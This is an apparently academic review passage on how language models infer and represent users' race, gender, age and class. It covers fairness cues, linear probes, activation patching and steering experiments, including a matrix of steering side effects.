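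A model may even infer someone's group from things that have nothing to do with the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 per cent when someone was simply walking down a street to 34.8 per cent when the sentence mentioned a place or thing stereotyped as female. Across all 124 male and female stereotypes, the effect was 73 per cent as large as when the person used the shop or took part in the activity.

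They also measured how likely four of the models were to begin the next sentence with "She" or "He". Going into the shop multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2, and walking past it by about 1.9. Even neutral places slightly raised the odds of "She", so the comparison isn't perfect. But the models' predictions clearly depended on more than facts about the person.

The experiment shows that two things can influence each other in a model's output merely by appearing in the same text, though it tested inference from a stereotyped object to a group and did not measure traits. In a related test, the sentence "Henry likes koalas" affected the model's guess about Michael's favourite food. A fairness test that changes only the description of a person would miss this influence.

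### Different cues, different conclusions

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for a group are interchangeable, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race with a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and gender with the same cues except dialect. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. The right advice never depended on the user's race or gender.

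For each request, researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue. These changes depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it signalled. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of cue, and 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

The choice of cue could even reverse the conclusion. Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine comparisons between Black and white users. In eight of them, the model favoured Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, in both cases by more than chance would explain. The same was true of eight of the nine comparisons by gender. Using a single cue would have given a different favoured group from the majority of cues in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender.

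Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. This doesn't contradict the result from Tonneau and colleagues, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. Any two cues will produce similar salary advice overall, because a surgeon earns more than a waiter whatever the surgeon's name is, so we can learn little from that similarity about differences between groups.

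Weeber and colleagues compared groups across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, and the results varied sharply by cue. Names in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, produced a significant difference between groups in only one combination, while users' own statements about their identity did so in 20. The researchers suggest that a model responds to such a statement as if it were a request for a tailored answer. Real earlier conversations, the most natural cue, produced differences in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those.

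### Traits without a group

Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. When told that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" more than 99 per cent of the time. They did so in only 14.5 and 9.7 per cent of cases, respectively, when the cue was African American English. OLMo-2 never inferred "Black" from the dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. The ratios of outcomes for Black and white users were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three kinds of advice, where 1 means equal treatment.

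A style of writing may therefore affect how a model treats someone even if the model doesn't use the concept of any group. A model could learn from its training text to link certain spellings and verb forms directly to a trait, without using the concept "Black person".

The earlier equation for a trait can show the difference. Add a term for style, *S*, with its own link of strength *s*:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T + c\,G + s\,S$$

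As an invented example, suppose the trait rises by *c* = 0.3 for each unit of the group concept *G* and by *s* = 0.2 for each unit of style *S*. A text in dialect that raises *G* by 0.1 and *S* by 1 then raises the trait by 0.23, of which 0.03 comes through the group and 0.20 through the style. An explicit label that raises only *G*, by 1, raises the trait by 0.3. Removing the link between group and trait would eliminate the label's effect, so the model would pass a test that uses labels, but 0.20 of the dialect's effect would remain. A repair that works for one cue may therefore do little for another.

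The result for OLMo-2 is only suggestive. When asked for the user's race, the model answered "white" for nearly every user who did not state one, and was right for only 65 per cent of those who said they were Black. It may be bad at answering this question, or it may represent the user's race internally without reporting it. The experiment also measured advice rather than traits, so we don't know whether a trait was involved.

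The other two models provide some evidence for both routes. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how the answers depended on the race the model had guessed, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the school grade needed to read the prompt. Reading level had a significant effect in all nine combinations of model and advice. The guessed race had a significant effect in seven, and in those its effect was consistently larger than the intended race's. Models seem to respond partly to the race they guess and partly to the writing itself.

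Hofmann and colleagues' results are consistent with two explanations. Their models may have inferred that the speakers were Black and applied an old stereotype, or linked the dialect directly to words like "lazy". The harm to the speaker is the same either way, but a developer needs to know which link to remove. Researchers could test this by varying features such as formality and spelling within a dialect, and checking each time whether both the traits and the guessed race change. Until then, anyone testing a model for fairness should use several cues that its users would produce, and report the result for each separately. Averaging the results could hide a bias against people who write in dialect if the model treats people with different names equally.

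## What probes find about groups and traits

Asking a model for a user's race shows only what the model will state. OLMo-2 never answered "Black" when the cue was a dialect, but it may still have represented the user's race. Researchers can check this with a probe, which reads the model's activations directly.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained some of the first probes for a chatbot user's group. They had two chatbots write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then fed each conversation to LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or "age", and so on), and recorded the activation *x* at the last word. The probe turns this list of 5,120 numbers into a probability:

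$$P(\text{group} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *θ* and the constant *b* until the probability is close to 1 for users in the group and close to 0 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested on the rest. At the best layers, the probes were right 98 per cent of the time for age, 94 for gender, 96 for education and 97 for social class. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar directions in several open chatbots. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports them for users whose names or occupations were the only hint.

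### What a high accuracy leaves open

The instructions told the chatbots to make each conversation reflect the user's group. An easy way to do that is to give women and men stereotyped interests, and a probe trained on those conversations may learn the interests along with the group.

In a simplified case, an activation consists of two numbers. *G* is 1 if the model represents the user as a woman and −1 if it represents the user as a man. *F* measures how much the conversation is about fashion. In the training texts, every woman talks about fashion (*F* = 1) and no man does (*F* = −1). Since the two numbers always agree, they predict gender equally well, and the usual penalty on large weights splits the weight equally between them, say 2 for each. Women then score 4, which the formula turns into a 98 per cent probability of being a woman, and men score −4, which gives 2 per cent. The probe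 classifies all the training texts correctly, but a man who talks about nothing except clothes (*G* = −1, *F* = 2) scores 2 and gets an 88 per cent probability of being a woman, even though the model represents him as a man.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticise the dashboard's training data on these grounds. They trained their own probes only on introductions in which users either state their group, for example by giving their age, or reveal nothing about themselves. The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy in all three models tested, which is not impressive in itself because the group is named in the text. But these texts contain no stereotyped hobbies, so if a probe later responds to one, it did not learn the connection from its training texts.

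Probes trained on plain statements may work badly on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes for 13 attributes, including gender, income and emotional state, in three small models. On new texts with explicit statements, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a mixture of real chats and prompts designed to get round safeguards, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43. The correct answers for this mixture were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on those answers scored 0.70 to 0.72 from the same activations, so the activations contained the information in a form that the first probes were not trained to detect. This fits the finding by Tonneau and colleagues that cues for the same group are not interchangeable. Anyone who audits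 a chatbot with a probe should test the probe on the kind of text that users write.

### Hints that outweigh what the user has said

Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to see what happens when a user's interests suggest one group but the user has named another. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or social class. Each simulated user introduced themselves, then spent six rounds asking for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers filled the templates with neutral items or with items stereotypically linked to one of the groups, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

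When users never stated their group, stereotypically Asian items raised the share of conversations in which the probe classified the user as Asian from 7.4 to 98.8 per cent in Gemma, and from 0 to 24.6 per cent in Llama. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the simulated user asked "What is my race?", but less direct requests could reveal the stereotype. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

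Other users stated their group and then talked about things associated with a different one. Stating the group reduced the effect of these hints but did not remove it. For non-binary users, white users, and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39 per cent. Llama was less affected, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. The hints also affected Gemma's answers. When they suggested a gender other than the stated one, between 8 and 26 per cent more of its replies to indirect questions mentioned that gender.

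The percentages for Gemma are less certain than they look because, even in neutral conversations, its probe gave increasingly random results as the conversation went on and tended to classify users as children. However, Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared, without a probe, the probabilities the model assigned to each group's name after "I think the race of this user is". They again found that stereotyped hints changed the result for many groups. The evidence that hints can override a user's own statement is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they do.

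Some of the hints were traits. In one template, the user complains that friends joke about them "being lazy", a trait the researchers took from a list of stereotypes about poor people. If this hint alone shifted the probe towards "low social class", that would show a link from trait to group inside the model, like the one Amidei and colleagues found in invented biographies. But each conversation drew its hints at random from all the topics, and the published results don't separate the effect of the laziness hint from that of others, such as miso soup.

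### Does the internal layout match real groups?

Even when a probe can read group information, that information may not be *faithful*, which Robbani uses to mean that like-minded groups lie close together. Robbani measured this in Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 169 groups that each combined two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

For each pair of groups *i* and *j*, Robbani first calculated how far apart their answers were in surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center:

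$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} W\big(p_i^{(q)},\, p_j^{(q)}\big)$$

Here *Q* is the set of questions that both groups answered, and *p* is the share of a group that chose each option. *W* is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. If 30 per cent of one group would have to move one step along the answer scale to match the other group, *W* is 0.3. For the second distance, Robbani gave the model a sentence stating each identity and measured the angle between the resulting activations. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

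Suppose the survey distances are 0.1 between groups A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. The fidelity is 1 if the activations also put A and B closest together and B and C furthest apart, and −1 if they reverse that order. A probe could tell the three groups apart equally well in both cases.

The usual method, which takes the whole activation at the last word of one prompt, gave a correlation of only about 0.17. That figure is misleading because it pools different kinds of groups, and distances between educational groups are not on the same scale as distances between religious ones. Within a single kind, fidelity was about 0.50 for combinations of age and party and for education and income, but 0.07 for race and religion.

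Robbani found a better match in the *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them, and the whole activation adds up their outputs along with much else, which can easily hide a signal in a few heads. But the best of 1,024 heads can also score well by chance, and when Robbani shuffled the group labels, it could still reach 0.34 to 0.46. The table therefore gives figures from a procedure that chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest. The last column shows how much the model's survey answers changed when the prompt gave a different identity, as a percentage of the answers' average error.

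| Attributes | Whole activation, best layer | Best head, corrected for luck | Movement of answers (% of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2 |

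Part of the match comes from wording, because labels for neighbouring levels of education or income are worded similarly and people at neighbouring levels tend to have similar opinions. After Robbani controlled for similarity of wording, one head that was faithful for all six combinations still scored between 0.35 and 0.59 on five of them. Its score for race and religion fell to 0.23, which could be chance.

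These results give the population view some support, since the model has learned something true about which groups think alike. The support is weakest for race, where stereotyping does much of its harm. The layout also fades when the prompt contains a survey question, which is when the model would need it. The same head's fidelity then dropped in five of the six combinations, including from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income.

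### Does the model use the information?

To test whether any of this affects the model's answers, Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the answer came to the new group's actual views. The average gain was 0.004, less than 2 per cent of the error of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points in the survey, but changing the persona from one group to the other moved the answer by only 1.7 points. The result was little different for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, where the gain was 3.9 per cent of the error.

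The first of these figures measures only net movement towards the truth. If a swap moved one answer 0.1 in the right direction and another 0.1 in the wrong one, the average would be 0, so the measure could miss a shift towards a stereotype that is false of the group. It also covers only opinions given as a single letter, such as "B", not traits or free text.

Robbani then copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, a technique called *activation patching*. Replacing the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 reliably changed the answers for only one combination, race and ideology, whose layout is among the least faithful. Age and party, which has one of the most faithful layouts, gave only a suggestive result. A faithful layout therefore does not guarantee that the model uses it. But the test had only 12 pairs of groups per combination, and it changed one layer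 at a time, so it could miss information stored across several layers.

The same study shows that a probe can predict survey answers better than the model does while learning little about how groups differ. For age and party, Robbani trained a probe to predict each group's answers from the model's activations. Its average error was 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers, but predicting the average answer of all the other groups gave an error of only 0.133. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, and it was almost useless for ranking the groups on any one question.

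Other experiments found much larger effects. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and class, and lets the user change it. Changing the estimate steers the model, using a probe's weights as the steering vector. To test this, they asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings and had GPT-4 match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 was right on 93 per cent of the questions for gender, 97 per cent for class, and all of them for age and education. These steering vectors came from a second set of probes, trained on the last word of the user's message. The original probes were slightly better at reading the attributes but worse at changing the answers, with a success rate of 80 per cent for gender, so the most accurate probe is not necessarily the one closest to what the model uses.

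Some effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). One man noticed that the chatbot was recommending dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the dashboard's incorrect estimate matched how the chatbot was treating him.

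A steering experiment shows what a representation can do when someone pushes on it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, examined what it does when nobody intervenes. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user's messages contained cues to race, gender or age, and ended each with a request for five films. For every pair, they measured how far the cues had moved the activations:

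$$s = \frac{\|A(\text{cued}) - A(\text{neutral})\|}{\|A(\text{request alone})\|}$$

If the cues move the activation by 3 units and the activation for the bare request has length 10, *s* is 0.3. In five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, cues that the user was Black changed the recommended films, and the films changed more in conversations where *s* was larger, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82. Cues that the user was white had no significant effect on the films in any model.

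Yan and colleagues also removed the average direction of a cue while the model wrote its answer. In Mistral, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films that fit a gender stereotype by 17 percentage points and left race-related films almost unchanged. But the targeted films became significantly rarer in only 7 of 18 settings, and in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction reduced age-related films nearly as much as race-related ones.

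The models used the signal, but it may not be a group concept. A user who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may get films about Black life because the model has inferred their race or because it is continuing the topic. Yan and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. Continuing the topic may also help explain why the effect is much larger than in Robbani's experiment, where the prompt named the group but supplied no related topics.

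### Probes for warmth and competence

The probes described so far detect groups. The best evidence on traits comes from Deas and McKeown's warmth and competence probes, which were trained on about 275,000 messages that each model had written to express given traits. When people compared pairs of these messages, their judgments mostly matched the intended traits. At most layers, the probes outperformed a classifier that used only word counts, so they did not depend on vocabulary alone.

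Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. A larger model judged the answers to be better when the probes rated the user as warmer or more competent. The odds of a higher quality rating were 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for users with the highest warmth score as for those with the lowest, depending on the model. Replies to users with the highest competence score contained 50 to 69 per cent fewer hedging words than replies to those with the lowest. These comparisons control for the length of the message and the reply, but not for how clear or difficult the question was. A muddled question may get a vague answer even if the model represents nothing about the person who asked it, and the researchers could not rule this out because they did not change the activations.

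In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored a tweet's author lower on competence and warmth the more strongly the tweet's language was associated with Black Americans (correlations of −0.52 and −0.32, respectively). Because the tweets could also have differed in content, Deas and McKeown repeated the test on pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in mainstream English. The competence gap was again clear, and the warmth gap was smaller but still significant.

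The training messages suggest that the probe may be responding to spelling, a simpler explanation than the model inferring the writer's race and then lowering its estimate of their competence. When Llama had to write as someone caring but unintelligent, it produced "i dont no alot bout computors". Its low-competence messages were also full of words like "gonna" and "aight", some of which are features of African American English. A probe trained on these messages will learn to associate nonstandard spelling with low competence, and will apply this to any text with similar spelling. The prejudice may still be real, because Llama itself produced this portrayal of unintelligent people. But it would link a style of writing to a trait, and need not involve the concept of a group.

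### Neurons that respond to race

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for the parts of a model that connect race with other ideas. They trained race probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two sets of texts. The probes were right 75 to 78 per cent of the time on machine-written toxic statements about minorities. On hospital notes, they were right 90 to 94 per cent of the time when the note stated the patient's race and 76 to 82 per cent when it gave only a hint, such as a need for a Spanish interpreter.

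Hu and colleagues next looked for the individual *neurons* corresponding to each probe. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. For each racial group, they took the 20 neurons in the last four layers whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe. To see which words each neuron makes more likely, they multiplied its vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into words.

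Many of the neurons promoted the names of groups, countries or languages, and one in Llama promoted Chinese surnames. A neuron linked to Black patients in Qwen promoted "racist", "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", and another promoted "slave" and "slavery". In all three models, neurons linked to Native Americans promoted words about colonialism.

Hu and colleagues describe these associations as stereotype-related, but few of them are stereotypes in the psychologists' sense, because slavery and segregation were done to a group and are not traits of its members. None of the example neurons promoted a word like "lazy" or "aggressive". The method would also tend to miss a neuron that did, because Hu and colleagues kept only neurons whose promoted words clearly pointed to the racial group.

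The researchers tested the neurons' influence on one task, guessing a patient's race from a hint. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Many of the white patients in these notes spoke Russian. The researchers reversed the effect of the neurons tied to explicit racial labels, so that they made those labels less likely when active. This corrected about 80 per cent of the targeted errors in Llama, 75 per cent in Mistral and all of them in Qwen. Neurons tied to countries and languages had less influence, even in Llama, where those for Asian countries were more active than those for the label "Asian". A neuron's activity is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The task was to name a race, so the experiment didn't test whether these neurons affect judgements of character.

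### From reading both to linking them

Suppose one probe classifies a writer as Black and another classifies the same writer as low in competence. The text may contain separate evidence for each, such as a mention of a Black church and a muddled question. The probes may also overlap because nonstandard spelling was common in both sets of training texts. Or the model may have inferred the trait from the group. Only the third explanation is entanglement, and the probes' accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct.

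By this standard, most of the evidence from probes concerns what can be read from a model. It is well established that small open models contain information about a user's group, and that stereotyped hints can change this information. Steering and ablation experiments also show that it can affect advice and recommendations. There is much less evidence that a group concept brings a character trait with it. The paired texts in two dialects come closest to showing this because their meaning is the same, but they do not control for overlap in spelling.

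Holmov and colleagues avoided the problem of the text by leaving it unchanged and steering the model's representation of the user. When they changed one attribute in Llama, the model's answer about that attribute flipped 78 per cent of the time, and its answers about the other 12 flipped 37 per cent of the time on average. A random change of the same size flipped only 13 per cent of the targeted answers, so random disturbance probably doesn't explain all of the flips in the other answers. The attributes are therefore connected to some degree. But the 37 per cent is an average over every pair of attributes, including income with education and anger with hostility, so it doesn't show how often changing gender or continent altered a trait.

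Researchers could test this with existing tools by building a group vector from plain introductions, adding it at one layer while the model reads a fixed message, and applying a competence probe at that layer and every later one. If the probe's reading changed at the layer where the vector was added, the group and competence directions would overlap. If it changed only several layers later, the model would be inferring competence from the group.

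## Does steering toward a group change other behaviour?

If a researcher adds a group vector while the model reads a fixed message, any change in a trait must come from the vector. But the change may have little to do with the group. The researcher may have accidentally built the trait into the vector, or adding any vector of that size might have had the same effect.

### What a steering test needs

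The vector should come from texts that name the group and little else, and the researcher should measure a trait that those texts never mention. If the texts about older people call them careful, a rise in caution only reproduces that description. The gender vector in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), for example, fails this condition because it comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes.

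*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a vector from a game in which one player decides how much money to give another, and tests it in a different game, where the model decides how much to invest with a stranger. Adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the model's money, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8 per cent. Answers to three placebo questions barely changed, so the vector does not simply make the model name larger numbers.

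The test also needs control vectors of the same length as the steering vector. A random vector shows the effect of a meaningless disturbance, but it is a weak control because a random direction among thousands will mostly miss anything the model uses. A stricter control is a vector built in the same way as the steering vector, but from a contrast that should not matter. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), vectors from pairs of same-race names changed far fewer decisions than vectors from pairs of different-race names. These placebo vectors tend to be shorter, so it is best to scale them up before comparing.

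Finally, testing a steering vector at one strength is not enough, because its effect can reverse at other strengths. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model gave away 15 of its 100 dollars without steering and up to 55 with an altruism vector at strength 3. Subtracting the vector made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers rose again. At extreme strengths, the model's stated reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

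Here is an invented example of a complete test, with caution scored from 0 to 100:

| Strength | "Older person" vector | "Younger person" vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 53 | 51 |
| 4 | 44 | 43 | 46 |

At strength 2, the "older person" vector raises the caution score by 10 points, but the "younger person" vector also raises it by 3, so only 7 points are specific to older people. At strength 4 all the scores fall, probably because the answers are becoming incoherent. A researcher who tested only that strength would conclude that steering toward older people makes the model less cautious.

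### A feature for Black patients

The closest thing to a direct test comes from medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the hospital notes of Black patients from those of white patients. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature activates on "Black" and "African-American". It also activates on pregnancy complications that are more common among Black women, and on cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and fights with the police.

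They then increased this feature while the model read a summary of a patient's hospital stay and judged whether the patient might become belligerent. If *z* is the feature's activation and *z*<sub>max</sub> is the strongest activation of any feature on that text, the rule is

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

Across 500 summaries, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would not have known why the answer changed.

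The difference between the two races is striking, but the model may not have inferred belligerence from race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so increasing it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. In the earlier equations, this would mean the vector contains a large *D*. Ahsan and Wallace chose belligerence because they had seen the feature respond to violence. The prompt also required the model to write down the patient's race before answering, and that text may have influenced its answer.

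The choice of steering strength also favoured a large effect, because Ahsan and Wallace picked α on 100 other summaries by looking for many "yes" answers in fluent text. This cannot be the whole explanation if they chose the strength for the white-patient feature in the same way, since that feature had almost no effect. Steering with a feature that responds to prison or gunshot wounds but not to race would help to show whether the effect comes from the group concept. If that feature raised the share of "yes" answers as much, the group concept might be contributing little.

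### Vectors for simulated survey respondents

Researchers can also put traits into a group vector on purpose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, wanted simulated survey respondents to differ from one another as much as real people do. When they described 500 people to a model in prompts, the activations for different people spread apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together again in the upper layers. They suspected that the identity information from the prompt weakens as it passes through the layers, so they added it back as vectors.

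They made vectors for 13 attributes, including sex, education, income and religion. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote 40 survey questions and, for each possible value (such as "low income"), five descriptions of a person. The model under study answered the questions as each of these people. The vector for value *j* is the average activation of the answers for that value minus the average for all values of the attribute:

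$$d_j = \bar{a}_j - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}$$

The researchers asked GPT-4o for questions that would bring out "attitudes, concerns, and potential biases", and for descriptions that included the group's "typical attitudes". The sample description for low income is of Alex, a man who works two minimum-wage jobs and is "cautious and skeptical of large corporations". A vector made from such texts includes GPT-4o's associations with poverty. If steering with it made a model more cautious, nobody could tell whether the model itself links poverty with caution or the link came from GPT-4o's descriptions. The researchers removed descriptions with explicit stereotypes by hand, but they may have missed less obvious ones among the "typical attitudes".

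A simulation can reasonably include attitudes if they are the right ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on 259 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They simulated 100 of its respondents, giving each a written profile and adding the vectors for that person's attributes at layers chosen for each attribute. They also added a vector for one of five languages, and random noise so that people with the same attributes would not all answer alike. The table shows how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

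| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile only | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary persona vectors | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Full method | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Full method without noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Full method without group vectors | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The full method is the most accurate in every model, and removing the group vectors reduces its accuracy more than removing any other part. But much of the improvement comes from the noise, which contains no information about any group. The noise was attached to the group vectors, so removing them probably removed it too. If so, the vectors alone lowered the error in Mistral only from 0.72 to 0.68, and the noise lowered it further to 0.56. The noise would then account for more of the improvement than the vectors in three of the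 four models.

The comparison also pools all 100 simulated people, so it shows that their answers are about as varied as real people's, but not that the simulated women answer like women or the simulated Catholics like Catholics. Giving each simulated person somebody else's vectors would be a simple check. If the fit stayed the same, the vectors would be adding variety rather than information about groups.

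The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Qwen2.5-7B, two random assignments of attributes to layers raised the error from 0.48 to 1.05 and 1.41. Wang and colleagues had picked the layers that gave the best fit to human answers, so part of the success in that model may come from that choice.

### Steering against bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first studies to measure off-target effects on social bias. It covered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics. Anthropic steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the model's general knowledge, its political answers and its bias on BBQ, a test with questions such as which of two men is lazy. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

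One feature activates on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, even though the feature does not necessarily activate on texts about age bias. Political features had similar side effects. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9 points.

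Some side effects of steering were welcome. Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent without making the model less accurate on BBQ.

Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature are an unreliable guide to what the feature does, so reading such texts is an unreliable way to pick a "women" or "older people" feature. The study is weaker evidence about groups and traits, since a feature for discussions of gender bias represents a topic rather than women or men. Turning it up may make the model treat any question about people as a question about prejudice. The scores were also noisy because they came from only ten sampled answers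 per question. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions had side effects about as broad as those of steering.

Steering may be less precise after *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from stereotypes before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers before fine-tuning, as intended, but afterwards it mainly suppressed answers unrelated to the stereotype. This difference may not show up in an overall score, so the researchers recommend checking which answers have changed. They suspect that fine-tuning confines the activations to fewer directions, so that a push along one direction affects more behaviours. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to be careful about applying results from models that haven't been fine-tuned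 to the chatbots people use.

### A matrix of side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *SteeringControl* that researchers had mostly looked for side effects on truthfulness and reasoning. Their benchmark also tests for effects on other behaviours, such as flattery and moral judgement. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of dozens of behaviours affects all the others.

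The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour, asking for clarification and refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they made a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour, and the researchers steered with those.

For each vector, the researchers found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote normally and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it. At each strength, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times. The prompts ranged from coding problems to angry customers, because a behaviour like empathy can appear only when the situation calls for it. Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, using a 1-to-4 scale for nearly all of them.

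The effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is the slope of the line that best fits the scores *s* for *j* at the various strengths α:

$$\hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\sum (\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

The researchers averaged this slope over the 96 prompts and multiplied it by the width of the range to get the total change in the score. For example, if the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average humour scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.5, the numerator is −4.0 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.3 + 5.0 = 1.2, the denominator is 10, and the slope is 0.12. The range is 4 wide, so steering from one end to the other raises the humour score by 0.48 points.

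Side effects were common. Of the pairs tested, 33 per cent showed a significant effect in Gemma-3-4B and about 50 per cent in the other two models. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded one point. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the whole matrix. It runs from short, minimal answers to answers that show initiative, give examples and explain step by step. Many vectors therefore make the model more or less expansive, whatever else they do. Differences in answer length explain at most 19 per cent of the effects, so a bias toward long texts in the scoring model would not fully explain the pattern.

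The effect of steering one behaviour on another often differs from the effect in reverse. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, one effect was positive and the other negative. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

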